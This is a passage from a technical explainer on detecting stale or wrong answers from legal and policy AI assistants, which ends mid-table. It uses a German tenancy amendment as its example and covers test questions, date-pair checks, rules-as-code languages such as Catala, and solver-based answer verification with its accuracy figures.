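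For section 574b, the operator could use this list:

| Question | Old answer | Expected answer from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I emailed my objection on 20 February 2025. Does it count? | No | Yes |
| Can I end my own lease by email? | No | No |
| Can I object by voice message? | No | No |

An assistant that still answers "no" to the first question has missed the change. One that now answers "yes" to the second has wrongly extended the change to section 568. A question about a tenant who sent a signed letter would not help, because the letter is valid under both wordings. Nicolaysen had the same problem with 219 of 880 main questions, for which the previous and current values were the same.

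The test set can also contain faults. Nicolaysen reopened the question set three times before running any model, because checks had found date errors. The scorer also could not interpret 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies because of their format, so an operator should count such replies separately instead of treating them as errors about the law.

One run per question is too few when answers vary. If the assistant gives the stale answer one time in five, one run has a 20% chance of catching it, five runs 67%, and ten runs 89%. The operator should also repeat the test after replacing the model or reloading the index, since either can bring back the old rule. Repeated tests still cover only the questions that someone thought to put on the list.

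### Moving the date across the change

In the second check, the system asks the same question twice, with one date before the rule change and one after, and the answer should reverse. Ahmed and colleagues used the same method in their date-only experiment. In the tenant example, the system asks whether an objection emailed on 20 December 2024 was valid, then asks the same about one emailed on 20 February 2025.

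| Email of 20 December | Email of 20 February | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Valid | The assistant applies each wording to its own period |
| Invalid | Invalid | It applies the old wording to both |
| Valid | Valid | It applies the new wording to both |
| Valid | Invalid | It has confused the periods or is guessing |

A system can also run this check on live questions. When a user asks about a recently amended rule, the system asks the question again with a date before the change. If the answer stays the same, the system sends the reply for closer review. It shouldn't block the reply automatically, because some answers should stay the same, such as the one about a signed letter.

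The same pair of dates can test a checker. Shah and colleagues gave their judges answers that cited a replaced document, with the question dated after the replacement in one version and before it in the other. The citation is an error only in the first version. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the question's date. If the test had included only the later dates, the model would have appeared to be an excellent detector. The four judges in the main study wrongly flagged at most 3 of the 48 citations that were correct for the question's date in any setting.

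Adding a date to a question can also hide the fault. Phan and Nguyen found at least 20 models with knowledge of the Vietnamese reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of them gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%. A model like this could pass the date test and still give the old rule to a tenant who mentions no date.

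The operator should therefore also ask the question without a date, "I just emailed my objection, does it count?", and compare the answer with the one given when the question includes today's date. Putting the date in the system prompt may not be enough. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

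### Linking past answers to clauses

The third check finds answers that users have already received. Software engineers use a similar method when a requirement changes. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) uses the term "impact set" for everything that a change may affect. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes a tool in which a user selects a regulatory clause and sees every software requirement derived from it. An assistant can keep similar links between clauses and its answers.

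For each answer, the system stores the clauses behind its claims, the versions it used, the date of the facts and a way to contact the user. The clauses should come from the claim check as well as the answer's own citations, because a model can cite one section and answer from memory. They should include definitions, because a change to section 126b, which defines text form, would affect every answer about emailed objections.

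Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the new section 574b reaches the store only on 9 January 2025. On 5 January a tenant asked whether an objection emailed on 3 January counted, and the assistant said no. When the new wording arrives, the system searches the answers linked to section 574b and finds this one. It loads the wording in force on 3 January, repeats the claim check and gets "contradicted". It then tells the tenant that the earlier answer was wrong, that the email met the form requirement, and that the objection must still arrive before the deadline. If the tenant may already have acted on the old answer, a person should review the message before it goes out.

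Some linked answers are still correct after the amendment. A tenant who emailed an objection in November 2024 was correctly told that it was invalid, and repeating the check with the November wording confirms this. Another tenant was told in November that an objection planned for March would need a signed letter. A signed letter would still be valid, so the correction is useful but not urgent. The operator can sort the corrections by the deadlines that are still open.

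The search starts from a list of the provisions that the amendment changed. As de Martim points out, the current text of a provision may not mention the act that amended it, so a search for the act's name can miss the provision. A store that records which act produced each wording can return the whole list. Missing links between answers and clauses are harder to repair. Where they are missing, the operator can search old answers for phrases such as "signed letter", but this will also find many answers that need no correction.

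### When the rules contradict each other

All three checks assume that the rule collection gives one answer for each date. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding places where a collection gives two. It counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave rule for professors and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because they never apply to the same person. By the same test, the old and new wordings of section 574b do not conflict, because they govern different dates. The search should therefore compare only clauses in force at the same time, or it will report every amendment as a contradiction.

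Comparing every clause with every other takes a lot of computation, since one local government's 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. The method first has a language model add a sentence to each clause describing what the clause covers and to whom it applies, then finds similar clauses by vector search. To favour contradictions over restatements, a model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original, and the system ranks the results partly by their similarity to the imaginary clause. These steps left about 31,000 pairs, which a small model reduced to 490. A larger model then judged each remaining pair together with the five clauses on either side.

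The researchers planted 100 contradictions in these policies. GPT-5.1 confirmed 76 of them and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because the exception that resolved the conflict was in the next clause. The models tested on this collection found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

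The method also found five real contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in a US Defense Department personnel manual. One university regulation gives employees without permanent status no right to file a grievance over dismissal, but another allows them to file a grievance if the university misapplied a regulation. Two university policies also name different forms for the same discrimination report.

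An assistant that retrieves two conflicting clauses may fail to report the conflict. *LegalWiz* (2025) warns that models often merge contradictory sources into one legally unsound answer. Shah and colleagues gave their judges the option to report that an amendment record conflicted with the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this option on 14 of the 24 errors that the incomplete record had hidden, and the other three judges used it on 0, 2 and 3. It is therefore safer to search for conflicts when loading a document and keep a list of them. A new policy with 40 clauses needs about 1,000 comparisons if the system checks each clause against its 25 nearest neighbours.

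When a question involves a listed conflict, the system should first check whether the clauses' dates, scope or legal rank settle it. If not, the reply should quote both clauses and suggest a course that is safe under either. For the discrimination report, that probably means filing both forms. The system should tell the dismissed employee that the rules conflict and that someone in the personnel office has to decide, because a flat "no" could lead them to drop a valid grievance. It should also alert whoever maintains the two clauses. Their correction counts as an amendment, so the system should then run the fixed questions and search past answers.

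## Rules written as executable code

The checks described so far mostly compare texts, and a language model usually judges whether they match. When a rule has definite conditions, an operator can instead write it as a program, run it on the user's facts and compare the assistant's answer with the result. This approach is called rules as code, or policy-as-code when the rules are a company's own.

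### The tenant rule as a program

In a readable notation, the rule on objections looks like this:

```
required form of an objection (section 574b)
    until 31 December 2024:   written form
    from 1 January 2025:      text form

is the form valid?
    look up the required form on the date of the objection
    written form:  yes, if it has a handwritten signature
                   or a qualified electronic signature
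    text form:     yes, if it is legible, on a durable medium,
                   and names the sender

deadline for the objection
    general rule:  two months before the lease ends
    exception:     the first hearing of the eviction case, if the
                   landlord did not explain the right to object in time
```

Because the rule contains its own dates, one program covers objections from before and after the amendment. Writing the program also forces the programmer to settle details that a written answer can skip. Siegmund notes that the old standard was section 126 of the Code or section 126a, which accepts a certified digital signature in place of a handwritten one. An objection sent electronically with such a signature was therefore valid even in December 2024, and a program that only checked whether it was an email would wrongly reject it.

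To check an answer, the system first extracts the facts from the conversation. Here, a tenant whose landlord had explained the right to object sent an email on 20 February 2025 about a lease ending on 31 May. From these facts, the program returns "form valid: yes" and "deadline: 31 March 2025". A language model then fills in the same two fields from the assistant's reply. The stale reply yields "no" and "31 March", so the mismatch in the first field shows which part needs correcting. The reply "Yes, an email is enough" leaves the deadline blank, an omission that a claim-by-claim check would miss.

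The assistant can also call the program before answering and put the result into words. This prevents stale answers rather than detecting them, but the comparison is still worth running because a model can misreport the result.

In both designs a model still has to extract the facts. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) measured how well a small model does this in *interwhen*, a system that checks an AI agent's steps against a written policy. The model made no errors on 398 values from user messages, such as phone numbers and countries. It is harder to tell from a message whether a landlord explained the right to object "in time".

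### Engines, calculators and a language for statutes

A policy engine receives requests from other software and decides whether to allow each one. Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source engine whose rules are written in a language called Rego. Rules in Cedar, a language from Amazon, permit or forbid an action on a resource. Cedar's engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permits it. These engines suit assistants that take actions, such as issuing refunds. To check an answer that only informs the user, the operator has to turn it into a hypothetical request, such as a request to issue the refund the answer describes.

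OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France, models a tax or benefit system as linked formulas and stores their rates and thresholds separately. A user describes a household and a period and gets the tax due or the benefit payable. If an assistant tells someone they will receive €310 a month, the operator can compare that figure with OpenFisca's result.

Catala is a programming language for translating statutes into code. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko describe how a programmer copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes the corresponding code directly beneath it. A compiler turns the result into an ordinary language such as C or Python. Catala differs from those languages mainly in how it handles exceptions.

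### General rules and exceptions

Statutes usually state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Merigoux and colleagues use the example of section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the sale of a home. A seller who has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years pays no tax on the gain. The next paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. Another raises the cap to $500,000 for couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions, and a later one cancels the exemption if the seller used it for another sale in the previous two years. A program that applied only the general cap would tax a qualifying couple on $150,000 of a $400,000 gain, although they owe nothing.

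Many programming languages work in the opposite order, with special cases first and "everything else" last. A programmer who rearranges the statute to fit can make it hard to see which lines an amendment affects. Default logic avoids this by keeping the law's order. A default has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / c

which means that if a holds, and nothing known rules out b₁ to bₙ, then c follows. For the tenant, a is "the landlord gave ordinary notice", b is "the landlord explained the right to object in time", and c is "the deadline is two months before the lease ends". If it emerges that the landlord explained nothing, the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact never removes a conclusion.

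Catala evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that rule's own condition holds. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error. The programmer marks each exception with the keyword `exception`. Without that keyword, a qualifying couple would fall under both caps at once, and the program would stop. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. According to Merigoux and colleagues, a conflict means either the programmer made a mistake or the law has a flaw, so a checker should return "undecided" and alert whoever maintains the code.

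### What running code adds

A program gives the same result for the same facts every time, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. Programmers can also test the program on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs. The tool runs the program on one example, records the conditions that determined the result, and works out inputs that would lead to a different branch. A lawyer still has to decide the right outcome for each case.

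The program can record which branch produced each result. With Catala, a reviewer can then read the legal paragraph written next to that branch. Translating the law this closely can also expose faults in other programs. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official French program for family benefits while writing their own version.

Consistency also means that one error affects everyone in the same situation. Merigoux and colleagues report that a faulty implementation at the US tax authority gave nearly a million Americans the wrong pandemic relief payment or none. The French state scrapped a military payroll system after three failed attempts to modernise a calculation with 174 bonuses and supplements. Some families had received a payment of three cents. Merigoux and colleagues blame the gap between the people who knew the rules and those who wrote the code, and propose that a lawyer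 and a programmer write the code together.

### Judgement, interpretation and missing facts

The most common objection is that many legal terms need judgement. Siegmund describes hardship as an open term that covers financial, medical, family and personal disadvantages. Courts cannot give extra weight in advance to a group of tenants, such as the elderly, because one 75-year-old may be very fit and another frail. Siegmund also rejects a fixed threshold for unaffordable rent, such as the 30% of income a programmer might choose, because paying 30% leaves a household on €6,000 with €4,200 to live on, but one on €1,500 with €1,050.

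The program should therefore calculate the form and the deadline but, like the text checks, leave hardship undecided. Merigoux and colleagues limit their approach to areas such as taxes, family benefits, pensions and billing contracts, where the law mostly describes a calculation, and do not claim that it covers terms like hardship.

Another objection is that programmers end up deciding what the law means. In Siegmund's example, a tenant does not object before the deadline and then falls seriously ill. Some lawyers would let the landlord refuse to continue the lease, while others would let the tenant object until the last court hearing ends, and Germany's highest civil court has not settled the question. A program that returns "too late" applies the first view without telling the tenant that it is disputed. A language model may do the same, and may apply the other view next time. In code,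 a reviewer can find the choice and change the branch to "undecided". Even "two years" in section 121 had to be interpreted, and Merigoux and colleagues encoded it as 730 days because a tax regulation defines a year as 365 days.

Users also leave out facts, which is risky with default reasoning because the general rule applies unless something triggers an exception. Suppose a tenant asks on 10 April whether it is too late to object and doesn't mention that the termination letter said nothing about objections. A program that assumes the landlord explained everything will wrongly answer yes. A Catala program avoids this by stopping when it needs an input that nobody supplied. An assistant can instead run the program with each possible value and ask the tenant what the letter said only if the results differ.

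Finally, code covers only some of the rules. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, extracted 427 rules from documents on AI and privacy, and a language model judged 59% of them testable. Only 50 could be tested from an assistant's inputs and outputs. Partial coverage is still useful if the system records which rules the code covers and sends the rest to the claim check. But a "pass" on the form of an objection can be mistaken for approval of the whole answer.

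Checks on single actions can also miss the procedure around them. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested code that checks an airline service agent's proposed actions. The agent succeeded in all four attempts on 87.5% of tasks that required refusing a forbidden change, up from 75% without the code. On tasks that required completing a permitted change, its average success rate per attempt fell from 43% to 21%.

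In a telecom company's policy, 54% of the requirements concerned the order of steps, such as diagnosing a fault before changing a setting. A check at the final action comes too late to enforce these. Kang and colleagues instead turned the policy into a graph of steps. Code stores the agent's position in the graph, and a language model judges whether each step is complete. The share of telecom tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61%. Because a model makes the judgements, the same conversation could produce different verdicts.

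### Keeping the code up to date

If nobody had edited the tenant program by 1 January 2025, it would have rejected every emailed objection. Its record would have cited section 574b each time, which could make the error more convincing.

Who has to make the edit depends on the rule. A benefits agency needs a current calculator to pay people correctly, so an assistant's operator may be able to use that agency's code. Nobody has a similar reason to maintain a program for section 574b, so the operator has to maintain one and have a lawyer approve each change. For company terms, the team that edits the terms should update the code before the new terms take effect.

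Dated parameters make simple updates safer. OpenFisca stores each rate or threshold as a list of values with start dates, so a new value doesn't overwrite the old one. The tenant program stores the required form the same way, so the operator can enter a change before it takes effect, as in the versioned rule store.

Other amendments change the program's structure. For business leases from before 2025, the version of the rule that applies can depend on whether the parties have since agreed to change the lease, so the program needs an additional fact. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the same act's new rules on shareholder meetings apply only to meetings called on or after 1 February 2025, so a program needs the date of the invitation as well as the date of the meeting. The act also lets people join a cooperative in text form, but the cooperative's own statutes may still require writing.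 Replacing "written" with "text" throughout the code would lose that exception.

Shared definitions create another risk. Suppose the code for sections 574b and 568 uses the same "written form" function, and section 568 still requires a signature when a tenant ends a lease. A programmer who changes that function to accept emails will fix the objection rule but break the termination rule. The correct fix is to point section 574b to a different function and leave the shared one unchanged.

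Regression tests, stored cases with known results that are rerun after every edit, catch this kind of mistake. The operator can build them from the fixed questions used to test the assistant. The question about ending a lease by email would expose the faulty edit, because the answer should be "no" both before and after the amendment. But if nobody notices the amendment, the old tests will keep passing, because they are based on the old law. The versioned rule store can catch missed amendments by flagging all code that cites a provision whenever it receives new wording for that provision. The checker should then return "undecided" for affected dates until someone has reviewed the code.

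### Code written by language models

Translating rules into code by hand is slow, and Datla and colleagues point out that tools such as Open Policy Agent and OpenFisca can be used only after experts have done it. They built a pipeline that uses language models for much of this work.

The pipeline splits a document into paragraphs and looks for words that signal a duty, a ban or an exception. A language model turns each relevant passage into a record with fixed fields, including whom the rule covers and its conditions, exceptions and requirements. A second model call looks for faults such as missing fields or a requirement that conflicts with an exception, and a third makes small repairs. The pipeline then merges duplicates and marks which rules can be tested. The fields for conditions and requirements still contain ordinary sentences, so a person or program must translate them into code before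 a policy engine can run them.

Two people annotated each passage independently, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The table compares the pipeline's output with this human version. "Passages covered" is the share of rule-containing passages for which the pipeline produced at least one rule. "Field similarity" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the records' contents match.

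| Document | Passages covered | Field similarity | Rules judged testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 | 33% |
| NIST AI risk framework (US) | 71% | 0.26 | 44% |
| HIPAA privacy rule (US health data) | 76% | 0.26 | 86% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% | 0.30 | 75% |

The paper describes the rules as close to strong human baselines, but the field scores don't support that claim about the rules' content. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with the fault-finding and repair steps covered 94% of passages but scored only 0.43 on conditions. Datla and colleagues report that the pipeline drops or softens qualifiers, struggles with nested exceptions and blurs the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". Any of these errors could reverse the result of a tenancy rule.

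Merging duplicates can also remove a duty. The pipeline combined two requirements of the AI Act on sensitive personal data. The first was to verify and document that other data would not be enough, and the second was to explain this in the official records of processing. A company could meet the first by documenting its test elsewhere and still leave the explanation out of those records.

The pipeline cost about $20 for the four documents, while experienced annotators would need 32 to 51 hours. That comparison excludes the time needed to check the output, and Datla and colleagues consider human oversight essential in high-stakes uses. With field scores this low, a reviewer has to compare every condition and exception with the source. Selected rules can still help. When the researchers added three health privacy rules to an assistant, violations, as judged by a language model, fell from 34%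 to 5% on 60 prompts, most of which tried to get around the rules.

Bhat and colleagues reduce the review by having a computer check part of the translation. For each rule, a language model writes a specification, a program and a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The specification states the rule in logic, for example that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card. The program tests a proposed refund. The proof shows that, for every possible input, the program accepts a refund exactly when the specification allows it. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

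Once Lean has proved that a program meets its specification, a person needs to compare only the specification with the policy. The researchers did this for all 20 rules of a telecom policy and found no mismatches. The comparison matters because small differences in wording produce different programs. The paper gives three versions of the refund rule. One allows refunds only to the payment source, another to the payment method or "a gift card", and the third to the payment method or "an existing gift card". Lean could prove a program correct for any of these versions.

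On 114 telecom service tasks, an agent based on a 30-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% without the generated checks, 83.8% with the Lean programs and 87.7% with Python programs that people had validated. Most of the gain came from information outside the policy text. Python checks based on the policy alone raised the score to only 42.1%. Adding rules that researchers found by studying the agent's attempts at 10 practice tasks raised it to 71.1%, and a check that the agent had finished the user's request accounted for the rest of the gain.

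One of the added rules concerned extra mobile data. The policy allowed at most 2 GB, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. A proof that the program matches the policy text can't reveal this kind of gap. The researchers corrected the policy and generated the programs again instead of editing the code by hand, which keeps the text and code consistent. Generation cost about $2 for the telecom policy. An operator who does the same should rerun the regression tests, since the model may translate an unchanged rule differently the second time.

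Vague policies produced checks that blocked too much. One safety benchmark included vague instructions, such as not to call tools before obtaining the necessary information. On that benchmark, the strictest set of checks raised the safety score from 49% to 72% but lowered helpfulness from 98% to 89% on tasks that the agent could have completed safely.

The proof also depends on which version of the rule the model received. If the model received the 2024 wording of section 574b, it could write a specification that requires a signature, a program that rejects the tenant's email, and a proof that Lean accepts.

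## Proving an answer correct with a logic solver

A logic solver can work with whatever facts the tenant has mentioned, whereas a rule program can run only when it has every fact it needs. The solver decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the rules, the tenant's facts and the opposite of the answer cannot all be true together, the answer must follow from the rules and the facts.

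The main example is Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the checks work and reports tests of them.

The system uses language models to translate each policy document into logic once, and people can correct the result. The models then translate each answer into the same logic, and the solver tests it against the policy. Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalisation. The solver's step is exact, so nearly all errors come from the two translations.

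### Turning a policy document into rules

The system splits the document into passages and gives each one to a language model. The model picks out the statements it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. Each variable has a name, an English description and a type, such as true-or-false, a number, or one value from a fixed list. SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)`. If a rule has an error, such as invalid syntax, the system sends it back to the model to fix.

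The system then joins the passages. Because two passages may use different variables for the same thing, it merges variables with high vector similarity. Merging is risky when rules resemble each other. "Form of the tenant's objection" and "form of the tenant's termination" are close in wording, and merging them would extend the change in section 574b to section 568.

One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, more than a person can comfortably review one by one, so the system offers several ways to vet the rules. An automatic check finds unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules as "if … then" sentences, which the system builds from fixed templates so that no language model can distort them. The solver can also generate test scenarios directly from the rules. If a reviewer sees that a scenario should be impossible, the fault must be in the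 rules, because generating the scenario doesn't involve translating an answer. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a report that links each rule to its source statements.

Vetting can expose gaps in the policy itself. An and colleagues vetted the customer service policy of the airline Ryanair, which offers a possible refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late. The policy does not make clear whether a passenger who took the late flight can also claim. It also states early on that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions later. The models turned the general statement and one of the exceptions into these rules:

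```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))

(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

If the airline refused to let a passenger board, both rules apply and they contradict each other. Catala has a keyword for exceptions, but AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* explains that all the rules in a policy apply at the same time and none has priority. The reviewer has to write the exception into the general rule, for example by adding "and the airline did not deny boarding" to its conditions.

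### From an answer to a verdict

For each answer, a language model writes one or more pairs of premises and conclusions, using the policy's variables. The premises are the facts in the question and any conditions in the answer. The conclusion is the answer's claim. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that they can enter the park.

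Three models make this translation separately, and the solver compares the results by meaning. For premises P and conclusion C, the confidence score is

confidence = (translations that imply "if P, then C" and leave P possible) / (all translations)

The score requires P to remain possible because an "if" statement is trivially true when its condition can never occur. If one of the three models omits a "not", the correct pair scores 2/3 and the faulty pair 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, so the system returns "ambiguous" instead of approving the answer. An operator can lower the threshold.

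When a pair reaches the threshold, the solver tests it in two ways. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules.

| Verdict | Can M, P and C all be true? | Can M, P and the opposite of C all be true? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | No | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises |
| Invalid | No | Yes | The conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | Yes | Yes | The conclusion depends on something not stated |
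| Impossible | No | No | The premises contradict the rules |

The results "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable" correspond to the labels "entailed", "contradicted" and "undecided" in a claim check. "Impossible" has no equivalent label. The system checks for it first because contradictory statements imply every conclusion, so "your email counts" and "your email does not count" would both come out as valid. The system can also report that it found nothing to translate, or that the text was too complex.

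When a reply contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual verdicts. AWS ranks the verdicts from worst to best as ambiguous, impossible, invalid, satisfiable and valid. A reply with one ambiguous claim and one that the solver has proved wrong therefore comes back as "ambiguous", and an operator who reads only the overall result will miss the proved error.

The checks report findings but do not block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the operator's own software has to decide what to do with each verdict.

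An and colleagues use a fictional park to show why a "satisfiable" result is useful. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports this answer, since it gives a total of $35.75.

The policy also lets visitors buy credits at $0.60 each and spend each one as a dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Admission then costs $38.125 before tax. The visitor can pay with 15 credits, which cost $9, and $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, which is within the budget. The solver returned "satisfiable" with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they do not, depending on whether they use credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the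 chatbot's "no" to be valid. Opus 4.1 assumed, without calculating the cost, that the lower discount made paying with credits more expensive.

### The tenant's email under both wordings

For emails, the two versions of section 574b could look like this in the solver's language:

```
until 31 December 2024
(=> isEmail (= isFormValid (and namesSender hasQualifiedSignature)))

from 1 January 2025
(=> isEmail (= isFormValid namesSender))
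```

Under the old rule, an email is valid only if it names the sender and carries a qualified electronic signature, the certified digital kind that section 126a accepts. Under the new rule, it only has to name the sender. The table assumes the tenant's email includes their name and shows the verdicts on two possible answers, first when the tenant says there was no digital signature and then when they don't mention one.

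| What the tenant says about a digital signature | Answer | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was none | "Your email does not count" | Valid | Invalid |
| There was none | "Your email counts" | Invalid | Valid |
| Nothing | "Your email does not count" | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| Nothing | "Your email counts" | Satisfiable | Valid |

The solver proves the same answer right under the old rule and wrong under the new one. The lower rows show how it handles missing facts. Under the old rule, whether the email counts depends on the signature, so the solver will not confirm either answer until it has that fact.

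Few tenants would have such a signature, so asking every one of them would be tedious. The operator could instead write in the variable's description, "Set to false unless the user mentions a digital signature." The models would then add this value during translation, and the solver would treat it as given. This would be convenient and usually right, but the proof would rest on an unchecked assumption.

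If one policy contains both rules without dates, they contradict each other for every ordinary email that names its sender, and the verdict is "impossible". One solution is to add a condition such as `isSentBefore2025` to each rule. If a tenant gives no date, the verdict would then be "satisfiable", and the assistant could ask when they sent the email. However, AWS warns against policies that need the translation step to compute a value, so ordinary code should compare the dates and pass on the result.

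The operator can also keep two policies and use the versioned rule store to select one by the date of the objection. AWS's numbered policy versions can't replace the rule store here, because they record edits to a policy rather than the periods in which a law applied.

Automated Reasoning checks also support only US English, so the operator of a German tenancy service would have to write the policy from an English translation of the Code. If the operator used the outdated translation described earlier, the policy would contain the old rule.

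### The test on 563 answers

An and colleagues tested the system on answers based on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They started with 391 question-answer pairs about 59 documents and created faulty answers by editing correct ones to remove a necessary condition, reverse a yes or no, or combine contradictory conditions. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve, including 14 to questions that the documents cannot answer.

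Nobody had vetted the policies that the system extracted from the documents. The researchers ran each of the 563 pairs three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. They ran the same test on other kinds of checker, including MiniCheck, a small trained model; RefChecker, which extracts and checks individual statements; and SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers. They also tested LINC, which also translates text into logic. LINC samples several translations from one model and takes a majority vote on a theorem prover's results for them.

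| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 1.8% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, two of three agree | 2.5% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
| LINC | 0.2% | 6.6% | 99.9% |
| Three model judges, all agree | 5.4% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
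| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| RefChecker | 24.6% | 76.0% | 91.9% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% | 88.5% |

In its strictest setting, Amazon's system approved 10 wrong answers in 558 decisions and failed to approve 85% of the correct answers. SelfCheckGPT approved 86% of the correct answers but also more than a fifth of the wrong ones. LINC approved only one wrong answer, partly because it approved just 76 answers in all. LINC produced no verdict in 696 of the 1,689 runs because it could not translate the question and answer into logic, a problem Amazon's system had 5 times.

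### What "99% sound" means

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for a different quantity:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all answers checked)

The researchers chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often requests will end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention, since a checker that approves nothing scores 100%, so they also report the share of correct answers approved.

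Soundness also depends on what share of the answers are wrong. A third of the answers in this test were wrong, and MiniCheck scored 88.5%. If only 2.5% had been wrong, it would have scored 99.1% with the same error rates. Soundness figures from different tests therefore can't be compared.

The system approved 179 answers, and 10 of them (5.6%) were wrong, so 99.4% is not the share of approved answers that were right. For the three model judges, the error rate among approved answers was 7.6%. Both rates would be lower in a service that gives fewer wrong answers.

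AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* advertises up to 99% "verification accuracy" on unambiguous translations. The paper's figure for accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, is 42.4%, because the system withheld approval from many correct answers.

The solver's advantage over model judges is smaller than the soundness scores suggest. With a single translation, the solver approved 4.8% of wrong answers and 28.0% of correct ones, similar to the three judges' 5.4% and 32.4%. The full method approved fewer wrong answers mostly because it required three translations to agree, which cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also nearly halved correct ones. Each answer was run three times, so those 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four different answers.

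In another experiment, the three judges received the extracted rules instead of the original documents. Their wrong approvals fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and their correct approvals fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. Some of the caution may therefore come from the extracted rules, which can omit parts of the documents, rather than from the solver.

The solver provides a better record than a judge. When an answer is valid, the solver returns the rules that prove it, and another program can check the proof. When an answer is undecided, the solver returns one scenario in which the answer holds and one in which it fails. A judge returns a written explanation, which was fluent but wrong in the park example.

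### Vetting the rules and rewriting the answers

The researchers measured the effect of vetting on the Ryanair policy with 62 test cases. Some were sentences from the policy, some came from a language model, and three people wrote the rest. Before vetting, the system approved 11 of the 44 correct answers (25%) and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the 44 correct answers (45.5%, still less than half) and none of the wrong ones. The improvement is encouraging, but this was one short test, and only about a third of the cases were held out during vetting.

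An operator can also use the solver's findings to rewrite answers. The researchers tested this on vetted policies from six businesses. When an answer was not valid, a language model received the findings and wrote a new version. The share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

How well this worked depended on the original verdict. Within five rounds, the model turned 83% of invalid answers and 69% of satisfiable ones into valid ones. For satisfiable answers, the two scenarios show which condition to add. Under the old tenancy rule, "Your email counts" could become "Your email counts if it has a qualified electronic signature." Rewriting helped with only 25% of ambiguous answers and none of the impossible ones. These verdicts often result from faults in the policy that changing the answer can't fix, such as a missing variable or two conflicting rules.

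The 46% comes from the system's own check of the rewritten answers, so it doesn't show how many were correct. In a second experiment, on ConditionalQA-logic, the researchers connected several checkers to the same rewriting prompt and let each one send answers back up to ten times. The table shows the share of answers each checker approved. The last column counts approvals among the 14 questions that the documents can't answer, where every approval is an error.

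| Checker | Before rewriting | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three model judges | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 as judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding prompt | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 14 of 14 |

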